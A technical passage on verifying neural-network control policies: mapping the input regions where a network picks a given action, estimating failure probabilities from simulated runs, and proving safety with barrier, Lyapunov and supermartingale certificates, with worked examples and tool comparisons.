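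In practice, the effect can be much larger because of the cuts between leaves. If a box is slightly too wide, it may extend into a neighbouring leaf that no real run reaches. The checker then has to follow an extra piece of the box where the policy picks a different action, perhaps pushing the cart left instead of right. After a few steps, this piece can be far from every real state.

To test whether failures in the model were real, König and colleagues took the start states that led to the first failure, divided them into 16 smaller boxes and checked each box separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes got past the step at which the original check had failed, so the failure at that step was spurious, even though the error per step was tiny. In the mountain car task, by contrast, 98.6% of the start regions without a proof contained a real run that missed the goal.

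Smaller boxes reduce the error but use more memory, which was already the main limit. A tree with seven levels of questions has up to 128 leaves, so in the worst case one box could turn into 128 at every step. VESPA discards boxes that lie inside another box with the same action, but it still ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 retraining runs for pole balancing. None of these runs ended with a proof for all 200 steps.

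Ordinary testing would not have settled the question either. König and colleagues selected six trees that balanced the pole almost perfectly in test runs, but the checker could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. They then simulated one of the trees from 100 million random starts, and only 12 led to real failures.

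## Finding all the regions where the policy picks a forbidden action

Most verifiers stop at the first state in which a policy breaks a rule. They return "unsafe" both for a collision avoidance network with a single tiny fault and for one that gives the wrong advisory in a third of all states.

**Preimage analysis** returns the whole set of states in which the network picks a forbidden action. Write X for the region to search, f for the network and Y for the forbidden outputs. The task is to compute

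Γ = {x in X such that f(x) is in Y}.

In mathematics, the preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce any of those outputs. The task is also called AllDNN-Verification, where DNN stands for deep neural network. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced that name.

### What the map is good for

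Engineers can use a map of these regions to collect more training data where the policy picks forbidden actions. They can also build the map into the controller, which then replaces the policy's action whenever the state lies in a mapped region. The size of the regions gives the share of bad states, so engineers can rank networks that all fail an ordinary check.

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) call this share the violation rate and suggest using it to estimate the probability of an unsafe action. That works only if every state in X is equally likely. A policy in operation visits a small and unusual part of the state space, such as the blood bank's one combination in 2.4 million, so a network with a violation rate of 1% could break the rule on every run or on none.

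The map also covers only single decisions, so it doesn't show whether following the policy ends in a collision. But it can make a closed-loop check more precise, as Matoba and Fleuret (2020) explain in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof had to allow several advisories in every cell where the network's advice changes. When Matoba and Fleuret divided three variables into 40 parts each, the network gave different advisories at the corners of 5.1% of the cells. With 200 parts, 1.0% of the cells still had this problem, and the resulting errors can build up from step to step. With an exact map for each advisory, a program can cut the set of possible states along the true boundaries and move each piece according to its own advisory.

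### Working backwards through the network

Matoba and Fleuret compute the map exactly for ReLU networks. Take a small network with two inputs, a and b, that both range from 0 to 1. It picks the forbidden action whenever

y = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a) − 0.5

is zero or more. The method starts from the output and works back to the inputs:

1. The forbidden action requires the outputs of the two neurons to add up to at least 0.5.
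2. If the first neuron is on and the second is off, their outputs are a − b and 0, so the condition becomes a − b ≥ 0.5.
3. If only the second neuron is on, the condition becomes b − a ≥ 0.5.
4. If both are off, the outputs add up to 0. Both can be on only where a = b, and there the sum is 0 as well. Neither case can produce the forbidden action.

The map consists of two triangles in opposite corners of the square. Each has an area of 1/8, so the network picks the forbidden action in 25% of states. Flat-sided regions like these are called **polytopes**. In a deeper network, the program repeats the procedure for each layer, from the last to the first. A layer of n neurons can split each polytope into as many as 2^n smaller ones.

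Most combinations of on and off never occur. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 neurons. It has 91 linear pieces, although 20 neurons have about a million combinations. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space along a straight line, and 20 lines can divide a plane into at most 211 pieces. With d inputs and n neurons, the maximum is

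C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. This gives 679,121 pieces for 64 neurons and four inputs, and about 4 × 10^14 for 256 neurons and eight inputs. A second layer cuts the pieces again. Once there are many more neurons than inputs, the maximum grows roughly as n^d, so an exact map runs into the same exponential growth as a grid.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports how long the exact method took on two small problems. It took about 3,175 seconds for a parking task with 20 hidden neurons and 6,363 seconds for a version of VerticalCAS with 21. The time doubled with one extra neuron, which suggests that the program tries every combination of neurons being on or off. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) describes a better method that starts in one piece and crosses into its neighbours, so it visits only pieces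 that exist. With one of its four inputs fixed, as in the test, the VerticalCAS network has at most 1,562 pieces, compared with 2.1 million combinations. According to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), a parallel program can list all the pieces of networks with thousands of neurons, though presumably only if they have few inputs.

### Why counting is harder than finding one

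No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth in general. In their paper on counting, Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the forbidden inputs is #P-complete when each input has a fixed number of decimal places. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions exist instead of whether one exists. The proof uses the logic-puzzle encoding behind the NP-completeness result, in which each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one forbidden input. A complete map is enough to work out the count, so producing the map is at least as hard as counting, which makes it "#P-hard".

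A search for one violation can stop as soon as it finds one, and anyone can confirm the result by running the network once. A program that counts violations has to keep going, because even after it has found a million there may be more, and no single input proves that the list is complete. For some problems, counting solutions is hard even though finding one is easy. For example, when every condition involves only two yes-or-no variables, fast algorithms can find a solution, but counting the solutions is #P-complete.

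Even a rough count of violations is hard to compute if the error has to be proportional to the answer. A program whose count was always within a factor of two would return zero exactly when there are no violations, so it would also solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any exist. Random sampling avoids this because its error is in percentage points. It can show with high confidence that the share of violations is below 0.1%, but not that it is zero.

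The exact counting method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any state in a box breaks the rule and whether any state obeys it. If the box contains both kinds of state, the program halves it and checks each half the same way. For a network with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, this took 234 minutes and showed that 79.1% of the inputs were safe.

### PREMAP: guaranteed bounds

Zhang and colleagues developed PREMAP to find most of the map quickly without including any wrong states. Let g(x) be the score of the forbidden action minus the highest score of any other action. PREMAP works as follows:

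1. Over the whole box, compute a linear formula that is never greater than g.
2. Wherever this formula is positive, the network certainly picks the forbidden action. These states form a polytope, which goes into the map.
3. Use random points to estimate which box has the largest unmapped part, split that box in two, and repeat.

In the example with the two triangles, a neuron's output is never less than its input or less than zero, so a − b − 0.5 is a valid lower bound on y. This bound maps one triangle exactly but misses the other. After splitting once at a = 0.5, PREMAP can use a different bound in each half and map both triangles completely.

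PREMAP can also use formulas that are never less than g, which give an over-approximation of the region. It uses the random points only to guide the splitting and estimate how complete the map is, so they do not affect either guarantee.

### ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe: maps from samples

ε-ProVe, the method that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues introduced along with the name AllDNN-Verification, replaces the formulas with samples. It runs the network on 3,500 random states from a box. If all of them are safe, it marks the whole box as safe, and if all are unsafe, it marks the whole box as unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the box, down to a minimum size.

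If more than 0.5% of a box is on the wrong side, the chance that n samples all miss that part is less than 0.995^n, which is below 0.1% for 1,379 samples. ε-ProVe uses more samples because it may test thousands of boxes and aims for 99.9% confidence in all of them together. It took 0.4 seconds on the network whose count took 234 minutes, and the 335 boxes it marked as safe covered 78.5% of the inputs, slightly less than the exact figure of 79.1%.

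ε-ProVe also has a guarantee about how much of the region it finds, but this one is weak in practice. If the region can be divided into boxes with sides at least k times the minimum size, ε-ProVe finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, because it may lose up to one minimum-size cell at each end of every side. With k = 10, that is 64% for two inputs and 17% for eight. A guarantee of 90% for eight inputs requires k = 153. A region with sloping sides, such as a triangle, can't be divided into boxes exactly at all.

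*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduced RF-ProVe, which aims to describe the region with fewer boxes. It runs the network on 20,000 random states and trains many small decision trees to predict where the network picks the forbidden action. Each leaf of a tree is a box. RF-ProVe takes the boxes where the network picks that action in every sampled state, tests each on 1,379 new states, and discards any that fail. In the hardest task, this test reduced the share of the mapped volume that was wrong from 3.4% to 0.3%.

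RF-ProVe's 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. For a map of 136 boxes, the confidence that all of them meet the 0.5% limit is at most about 87%. RF-ProVe also skips the new test if a box already contains 1,379 training states. This weakens the guarantee further, because the box's boundaries were fitted to those same states.

### How the tools compare

The table gives the coverage and time of each of the four methods, as compared in the survey by Marzari and colleagues. The survey takes its results from the RF-ProVe study, so the developers of ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe ran the tests themselves. CartPole is the pole-balancing task again, and in Dubins rejoin the policy steers an aircraft back into formation with a leader.

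| Task | Network | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | 4 inputs, 21 hidden neurons | 100%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 4 inputs, 2 × 64 | Too large | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 8 inputs, 2 × 64 | Too large | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 8 inputs, 2 × 256 | Too large | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

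The target coverage was 90% for VerticalCAS and Dubins rejoin, and 75% for the other two tasks. PREMAP's maps contain no wrong states. RF-ProVe's measured error was 0.06% for VerticalCAS and 0.3% for the other tasks, and ε-ProVe's was between 0.02% and 0.5%.

The tools differ most on Dubins rejoin. PREMAP stopped at 1,002 polytopes, probably because of a limit on the number of splits, and ε-ProVe had memory problems at 4,929 boxes. RF-ProVe reached the target with 136. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents PREMAP2, which outperforms the original PREMAP, so the gap may now be smaller. If the program that computes the exact map really tries all 2.1 million combinations, its time of 6,352 seconds is also a poor guide to what exact methods can do.

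**Coverage** in this table is the share of the region's volume that the map includes. The region is the set of states, within a limited box of inputs, where the network picks one particular action. None of these actions is forbidden. In CartPole, for example, the action is pushing the cart left.

The boxes can be very small. If every input in Dubins rejoin ranges from −1 to 1, the box covers about three millionths of the input space. The boxes can also include impossible states. In the lunar lander task, the box allows values from 0.9 to 1 for the two sensors that detect whether each leg is touching the ground, but these sensors only output 0 or 1.

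The coverage figures are estimates from 10,000 random states, so a figure of 90% has a margin of error of at least 0.6 percentage points.

### What the missing tenth can contain

Much of the missing volume probably lies along the edges of the region. The largest box that fits inside one of the two triangles covers only half of it, and reaching 90% takes nine boxes per triangle. The remaining tenth is a jagged strip along the sloping side. A state that drifts into the forbidden region crosses this strip first, so a controller that relies on the map would react too late.

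RF-ProVe may also miss small, separate pockets. If a pocket takes up 1/100,000 of the input box, there is an 82% chance that none of RF-ProVe's 20,000 training states falls inside it. Missing it would hardly change coverage, but the policy might pass through that pocket on every run.

The over-approximation is therefore the safer choice for blocking actions at runtime, because it includes every state where the policy picks a forbidden action. PREMAP produced one with 43 polytopes in 42 seconds for a slightly easier target in Dubins rejoin. Its volume was 1.24 times that of the true region, so the controller would sometimes block the policy unnecessarily. An engineer could also map the states where the policy picks a permitted action and block the policy everywhere else. If that map is built by sampling, the policy could still pick a forbidden action in up to 0.5% of each "permitted" box.

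Sampling is least reliable when the forbidden action is rare, as it should be in a well-trained policy. If the network picks it in one state out of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 states contains about one example, too few to map the region or estimate coverage. ε-ProVe marked the entire input region as safe for one of the ACAS Xu networks and for a robot navigation network with 22 inputs. Both results were correct, but Marzari and colleagues could confirm this only by running VeriNet, a conventional verifier that checks whether any violation exists.

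## Estimating failure probabilities from simulated runs

The sampling methods in the previous section test one decision at a time. A checker can also sample whole runs of the policy in its environment, which gives a closed-loop result without a list of states. This is **statistical model checking**:

1. Fix the policy, the start state and the maximum number of steps.
2. Simulate a run, drawing each chance event at random with the probability it has in the model.
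3. Record whether the run fails.
4. Reset the simulator and repeat until there are n independent runs.
5. If k of them failed, report k/n as the estimated failure probability, with an error ε and a confidence 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a result might be "2.9%, give or take one percentage point, with 95% confidence". The 95% confidence means that if many people repeated the whole check, at most 5% of them would get an estimate off by more than ε.

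### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true failure probability and p̂ = k/n the estimate. Let X be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Applying this to e^(tn(p̂ − p)) gives, for any positive t,

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tnε) × (average of e^(t(X − p)))^n.

The power of n appears because the runs are independent. Hoeffding proved that the average in brackets is at most e^(t²/8). With t = 4ε, which gives the tightest bound, the right side becomes e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the total probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

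n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 18,445 runs. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, so a task with 300 variables needs no more runs than a task with three. Halving ε takes four times as many runs, but lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles the number, to 38,005.

For a small task, enumeration can take less computation than sampling. In the blood bank, 18,445 runs of 200 steps require about 3.7 million decisions, while the exact calculation needed the policy's action in only 5,209 states. Sampling is useful when the chain is too large to store.

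*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead of Hoeffding's formula. The interval's upper end is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures in n runs would be δ/2, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of k or more failures would be δ/2. For the same error and confidence, this method needs at most 9,701 runs.

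The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is less reliable because it misses the true value more often than its stated confidence allows when p is close to 0 or 1. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers. Five of eight tools used a method with a proven guarantee when the user sets the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the user sets the precision.

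A checker should compare the upper end of the interval with the permitted failure rate, because the estimate alone may be too low. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) did this with policies for simulated robots and a limit of 5%. One policy failed in 4.6% of 10,000 runs, but they rejected it because the upper end of the interval was 5.1%.

The same approach can estimate an average reward, as *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) proposes for policies that imitate an expert. If the reward of a run lies between a and b, Hoeffding's formula gains a factor of (b − a)², so a wide range can make the guarantee useless. In one of GS and colleagues' tests, the average reward over 10,000 runs was 26.45, but the guaranteed lower bound was −273.54. These figures imply that they allowed for a range about 20,000 wide.

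### Tests that stop early

Often the user only needs to know whether the failure probability is above or below some limit. The **sequential probability ratio test** can decide this with fewer runs because it checks the evidence after each run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The user picks two failure rates, one on either side of the limit, and the acceptable chance of each kind of error. The range between the two rates is the indifference region, where either answer is acceptable.

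Suppose the limit is 1%, the two rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, and each kind of error may happen 5% of the time. The test keeps a score, which starts at zero:

- A failure is three times as likely at 1.5% as at 0.5%, so it adds ln 3 = 1.099.
- A clean run is slightly less likely at 1.5%, so it adds ln(0.985/0.995) = −0.0101.
- If the score falls to ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944, the policy passes. If it rises to 2.944, the policy fails.

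A policy with no failures passes after 292 runs, and each failure adds about 109 more. The robot on the slippery floor, whose true risk is 0.1%, would need about 330 runs on average. Estimating its risk to within half a percentage point with Hoeffding's formula would take 73,778 runs. That would give a number, while the test only gives a yes or no. *SOCRATES* (2020) uses the same test for single decisions, with random inputs in place of runs.

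It is invalid to recompute an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. The interval can be narrow just because the first runs happened to agree, so this stopping rule makes wrong estimates more likely. Budde and colleagues found that several tools use it by default.

### What the runs cover

Statistical model checking inspects only the states that come up in the simulated runs, so it usually misses rare ones. For example, 18,445 runs of the blood bank's policy have less than a 1% chance of including its rare order for 19 units.

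The result covers every start state only if the checker lists the start states and samples runs from each one. Drawing the start state at random gives an average risk, which can hide a high-risk start state. For example, the robot on the slippery floor has a 5.4% risk when it starts in a random cell of column 1, but a 24.3% risk when it starts in (1,1).

If each start state is sampled separately, the number of runs again grows exponentially with the number of start variables. Four variables with ten values each give 10,000 start states and require 184 million runs. Six variables require 18 billion runs. The confidence also applies to each estimate separately, so among 1,000 start states, as many as 50 estimates could be off by more than ε. Dividing δ by 1,000 gives 95% confidence that all 1,000 estimates are within ε, but it raises the number of runs per start state from 18,445 to about 53,000.

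### A map of crash risk on Racetrack

In 2020, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues applied statistical model checking to neural policies and called the combination deep statistical model checking. Their test task was *Racetrack*, in which a car must drive across a grid from a starting line to a goal line without hitting a wall. The state is the car's position and its speed in two directions. At each step, the policy can change each speed by one unit or leave it alone. The road is slippery, so one time in five the change has no effect.

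Researchers estimated the probability that the car would crash when starting at rest from each cell of the map, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Colouring the cells by risk shows where the policy is weak. On the smallest track, the risk was mostly below 10%, but on two others it was above 50% over large areas. According to the project's website, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, engineers can use the coloured map to choose where to retrain the network.

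A high risk may result from a poor policy or may be unavoidable on a slippery road. To distinguish the two, the researchers made the road more slippery, so that half of all speed changes failed, and used a conventional model checker to compute the best possible probability of reaching the goal from each cell. The trained policy came close to that probability only near the goal line. Elsewhere, a better policy could have reached the goal much more often, though even the best one would sometimes have failed.

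The maps also showed weaknesses that the average training reward did not show. On one track, the average reward and the overall probability of reaching the goal both rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, but the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track with two routes to the goal, a policy whose training episodes all began at the starting line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive the upper one.

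In 2022, the researchers measured how the method scales by dividing each cell of a track into smaller cells. The largest version had almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per start cell hardly increased, and the time per start cell grew only in proportion to the length of the track, because the runs became longer. The number of runs depended more on the quality of the policy. Policies that nearly always succeeded or nearly always crashed needed few runs, and those in between needed the most.

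Covering all the start cells still took a lot of computation. The whole study used 158,377 hours of processor time, or about 18 years on one processor. The largest map has at most 24,750 cells, and the car always started at rest, so the runs started from only about one in 6,000 of the states. The results therefore include a car entering a bend too fast only if the policy itself got it into that situation.

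### Checking during training, and PyDSMC

These estimates can guide training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) pause training at regular intervals to estimate how often the policy succeeds when it starts from the start states and from an archive of states it has visited. They compare each success rate with the best rate seen so far in similar states, then resume training with more weight on the states where the gap is largest.

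On one *Racetrack* map, a policy trained with a standard method reached the goal with probability 50%. The probability was 65% with Go-Explore, which restarts training runs from promising states without checking the policy's success rate there, and 74% with the new method. An earlier version of the new method, from 2021, estimated success rates only from the start states, so it worked only if these covered the state space well.

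Deep statistical model checking originally needed a formal model of the task that a program could run, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out. Most training environments are ordinary simulators without such a model. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) introduced a toolbox that works with any simulator that uses Gymnasium, the standard interface for such environments. The user defines a failure and sets either the precision of the estimate or a limit on time or runs, and the toolbox picks a statistical method.

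Experiments with the toolbox showed that training curves are a poor guide to which version of a policy to deploy. In two tasks, the version with the highest reward during training performed substantially worse than the best version. Training rewards can mislead because training runs include deliberate random actions and the policy keeps changing as the rewards are collected. A checker who compares many versions and picks the one with the lowest estimated failure rate should test it again on new runs, because its low estimate is likely to be partly luck.

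PyDSMC uses the textbook interval by default. For a policy that moves through a grid with moving obstacles, it gave an interval from 0 to 0 for the probability of a collision after 1,000 runs, because the estimated standard error is zero when there are no failures. Other properties of the same policy needed up to 249,000 runs, so the evidence about collisions was probably much stronger than 1,000 runs would provide. But if a user had asked only about collisions, the tool would have stopped at 1,000 runs, when the true probability could still have been 0.3%. PyDSMC also offers the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is the better choice for a safety claim.

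### When no run fails

The 0.3% comes from a simple rule. If a policy fails with probability p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this equals 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million clean runs. The table shows how long this would take on two simulators. The first computes a million steps per second, and each run lasts 200 steps. The second is the Atari game *Breakout*. PyDSMC took 10 hours and 38 minutes to complete 10,000 *Breakout* runs, or 3.8 seconds per run, partly because the runs averaged more than 26,000 steps.

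| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Fast simulator | *Breakout* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Under 0.1 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.6 seconds | 3.2 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 10 minutes | 133 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 7 days | About 360 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the checker would need 4.7 million runs to support the same claim. The policy must also be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. The probability of three million clean runs is only 22% if the true failure rate is one in two million, and 74% if it is one in ten million. Reijsbergen notes that the first failure in a highly reliable system can take impractically long to appear. A later section describes ways to reach rare failures with fewer runs.

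The bound applies to one run, but a deployed policy may run thousands of times. After 10,000 clean test runs, the bound is 0.03% per run. Over 1,000 runs in operation, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 26%.

The risk can grow faster when progress toward a harmful outcome carries over from one attempt to the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several milestones. The tester starts the agent at each milestone a few times and records whether it reaches the next one. Suppose there are four milestones, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, the tester can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps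 its progress, the tester can conclude this for only ten attempts.

Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. A limit on the average chance isn't enough. Suppose an accident requires two braking failures in a row, and each happens 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability of an accident is 0.01%. If both happen whenever the road is icy and never otherwise, the probability is 1%.

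### Noise, wrong models and opponents

The estimate holds only for the distribution that the simulator draws from. GS and colleagues tested a policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal. Without noise, it failed in 2.9% of runs. Adding noise to its actions made almost no difference, but adding noise to its sensor readings as well raised the failure rate to 68%. The 2.9% and 68% estimates each came from 10,000 runs, with a margin of error of around one percentage point or less. More runs without noise would have made the 2.9% estimate more precise, but they would not have shown how often the policy fails when its sensors are noisy.

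GS and colleagues therefore tested each policy under a range of noise levels and certified it only for the levels where the upper bound stayed below 5%. Each added source of variation multiplies the number of combinations to test, as it does with start states.

If the simulator uses probabilities estimated from data, the checker has to allow for errors in those estimates as well. *RECREG* (2026) presents a safety filter that uses simulated runs in a learned model to block risky actions during training. Sampling error may be at most half of the total permitted error, which leaves the other half for errors in the model but requires four times as many runs.

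An opponent's choices don't follow a fixed distribution, so no number of random runs can estimate the risk they pose. The robot's 0.1% risk on the slippery floor assumes that it slips by chance. If an opponent can decide when the floor is slippery, the robot can fall every time.

A model may contain open choices that the checker does not detect. Budde and colleagues needed models without open choices for their experiments, so they had each one made uniformly at random. This is fine for comparing statistical methods, but in a safety check it would give the risk against an opponent who acts at random. Simulating one strong opponent is not enough either, because a different defence may escape the policy, as in the endgame of king and rook against king.

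### Is a statistical guarantee enough?

GS and colleagues argue that estimating failure probabilities from simulated runs is the practical option. Companies often sell a policy as a program that returns actions without revealing its weights, so the buyer can't analyse the network. Even with the weights, proofs are infeasible for many tasks. To bound the failure rate, the buyer only needs to be able to run the policy, and can decide in advance what rate is acceptable.

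This argument is strongest when the property is itself a probability. The robot sometimes falls into the pit, so nobody can prove that it never does, but sampling can estimate how often it falls. Like a simulation, a proof depends on a model. The proof for VerticalCAS assumed an intruder in level flight, so it doesn't cover a climbing intruder, and neither does a simulation that leaves that case out.

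Proof is useful because sampling is unlikely to find some failures. Bak and Tran, for example, used backward search to find a high-speed near-collision that had not appeared in 150 million simulated encounters. The networks' overall failure rate in simulation might look acceptable, but that does not help a pilot who meets the conditions for that failure. And if an attacker can create those conditions, it doesn't matter how often they occur in the simulator.

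A statistical guarantee is enough if the checker can simulate enough runs to confirm that the failure rate is within the permitted limit and knows the probabilities of the chance events, and if no opponent could exploit a rare failure. The blood bank meets these conditions as long as future demand resembles the demand in the model. An estimate of its stockout risk to within a percentage point would be almost as useful as the exact figure of 2.9%.

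Simulated runs are not enough to show that a collision avoidance policy is safe, because the tolerable failure rate is very low and other pilots don't choose their manoeuvres from a known distribution. Three million simulated encounters without a failure would rule out a failure rate of one in a million with about 95% confidence, but only if other aircraft fly like the simulated ones. Covering every manoeuvre another aircraft could make requires a worst-case proof.

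## Proving safety without listing states

A checker can prove worst-case safety without following every run. It can draw a boundary between the start states and the unsafe states, then prove that no single step under the policy crosses it. The system therefore stays on the safe side for any number of steps. The boundary is described by a function over the state space, which is called a **certificate** of safety once the checker has proved that it meets certain conditions.

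### A boundary that no step crosses

As in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, f(x, π(x), w) is the next state under the policy π and a disturbance w. A **barrier certificate** is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every start state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ 0 for every possible w.

A run starts where B is at most zero, and the third condition keeps B at most zero at every step. So the run can never enter an unsafe state, where B is positive.

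Take a small vehicle on a track 3 metres wide. The state x is its distance from the centre line in metres, negative on the left. It starts within 1 metre of the centre, and it is unsafe at 1.5 metres or more. The track slopes away on both sides, so without steering the distance grows by 20% per step. The policy steers back by 0.6 times the distance, but by at most 0.5 metres per step, and wind can push the vehicle up to 0.1 metres either way. The next position is

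x' = 1.2x − s(x) + w,

where s(x) = relu(0.6x + 0.5) − relu(0.6x − 0.5) − 0.5 is the steering, computed by a network of two neurons.

Try B(x) = |x| − 1.2. It is at most −0.2 in the start states and at least 0.3 in the unsafe states. For the third condition, we need the largest x' that can follow any x between −1.2 and 1.2. While the steering is below its limit, x' = 0.6x + w. To the right of that range, x' = 1.2x − 0.5 + w, and to the left, x' = 1.2x + 0.5 + w. All three formulas rise with x, so the largest x' comes from x = 1.2 with the wind at 0.1:

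1.44 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.04.

By symmetry, the smallest is −1.04. Both are within 1.2 metres of the centre, so the vehicle never leaves the track for any wind within the limit.

If the wind can reach 0.3 metres, the same B fails, because x = 1.2 can lead to 1.24. But B(x) = |x| − 1 still works, since x = 1 leads to at most 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that the policy is unsafe. With a steady wind of 0.32, the vehicle goes from 1 metre to more than 1.5 in ten steps, so no barrier certificate exists.

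### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

A barrier shows that a system avoids unsafe states, but not that it reaches a target. A **Lyapunov function** V shows that the system settles at a target state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Without wind, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function for the vehicle wherever |x| is below 2.5. At 2.5, the steering only cancels the growth, so the vehicle stays where it is. A system's **region of attraction** is the set of states from which it settles at its target. For the vehicle, this is the region between −2.5 and 2.5 if we ignore the edges of the track.

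A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety. If V is at most c in every start state and above c in every unsafe state, then V − c is a barrier certificate.

Checkers usually prove the decrease only inside a limited box, and a run might leave the box while V is still falling. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) deals with this by finding c*, the lowest value of V among the states outside the box that a single step could reach. A run that starts in the box with V below c* can't leave, because V would have to rise. A Lyapunov function verified over a box may therefore guarantee convergence from only part of it. In one test, balancing a pendulum, the region with this guarantee had an average area of 132 for the best type of network, less than a quarter of the box's area of 576.

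### Bounding the probability under random dynamics

When chance can push the system anywhere, no boundary is impossible to cross. The checker can instead use a **supermartingale**, a function whose average value after a step is never higher than its present value. Let V be such a function, never negative and at least 1 in every unsafe state. Then

P(the run ever becomes unsafe) ≤ V(x₀),

where x₀ is the start state. To see why, stop each run when it first becomes unsafe. After any number of steps, the average of V over all runs is still at most V(x₀). Every failed run contributes at least 1 to that average, so the share of failed runs can't exceed V(x₀).

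Suppose the vehicle is k steps from the edge of a track that has only one edge. At each step it moves one step away with probability 0.9 and slips one step closer with probability 0.1. Let V = 9^(−k), which is 1 at the edge. Its average after one step is

0.1 × 9V + 0.9 × V/9 = V.

From six steps away, the probability of ever going over the edge is therefore at most 1 in 531,441. Supporting that claim by simulation would take about 1.6 million runs without a failure, each long enough to represent unlimited driving.

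This proof fails if a wall on the far side keeps the vehicle within six steps of the edge. At the wall, the vehicle stays put with probability 0.9, so the average becomes 0.1 × 9V + 0.9V = 1.8V. The proof should fail here, because the vehicle will eventually slip six times in a row and reach the edge. For this reason, Clark and Fan warned in 2023 that a common type of barrier for random dynamics doesn't guarantee safety with probability 1.

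For a run of T steps, the checker can let the average of V rise by up to ε per step, which bounds the risk by V(x₀) + εT. At the wall, ε is 0.8/531,441, so the risk over 200 steps is at most 0.03%.

For a small Markov chain, solving the exact equations, as Storm does, is better. Their solution is also a supermartingale, with equality in every state that is not unsafe. A certificate only has to satisfy an inequality, so one formula can cover infinitely many states, but it gives a bound instead of the exact risk.

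### Learning a certificate and proving it

For the vehicle, a guess was enough. With several variables and a neural policy, the right formula is hard to guess, so researchers train a network to serve as the certificate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train the policy and the Lyapunov function V together:

1. Train the policy to imitate a standard linear controller, so that V has a reasonable policy to start from.
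2. Train V on sampled states with the penalty relu(V(x') − V(x) + δ), which is zero if V falls by at least δ.
3. Train both networks together. At regular intervals, start from random states and move in the direction that increases V(x') − V(x), to find states where V does not fall. Add these to the training data.
4. Divide the box into cells, and use a solver to compute an upper bound on V(x') − V(x) over each cell. If every bound is negative, the proof is complete.
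5. Otherwise, add the violations that the solver found and return to step 3.

The search in step 3 takes little computation but can miss a violation, so the proof in step 4 is still needed. Someone verifying a finished policy keeps it fixed and retrains only V. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how the same kind of loop finds barrier certificates, and calls it surprising that an imprecise learner and a formal verifier work so well together.

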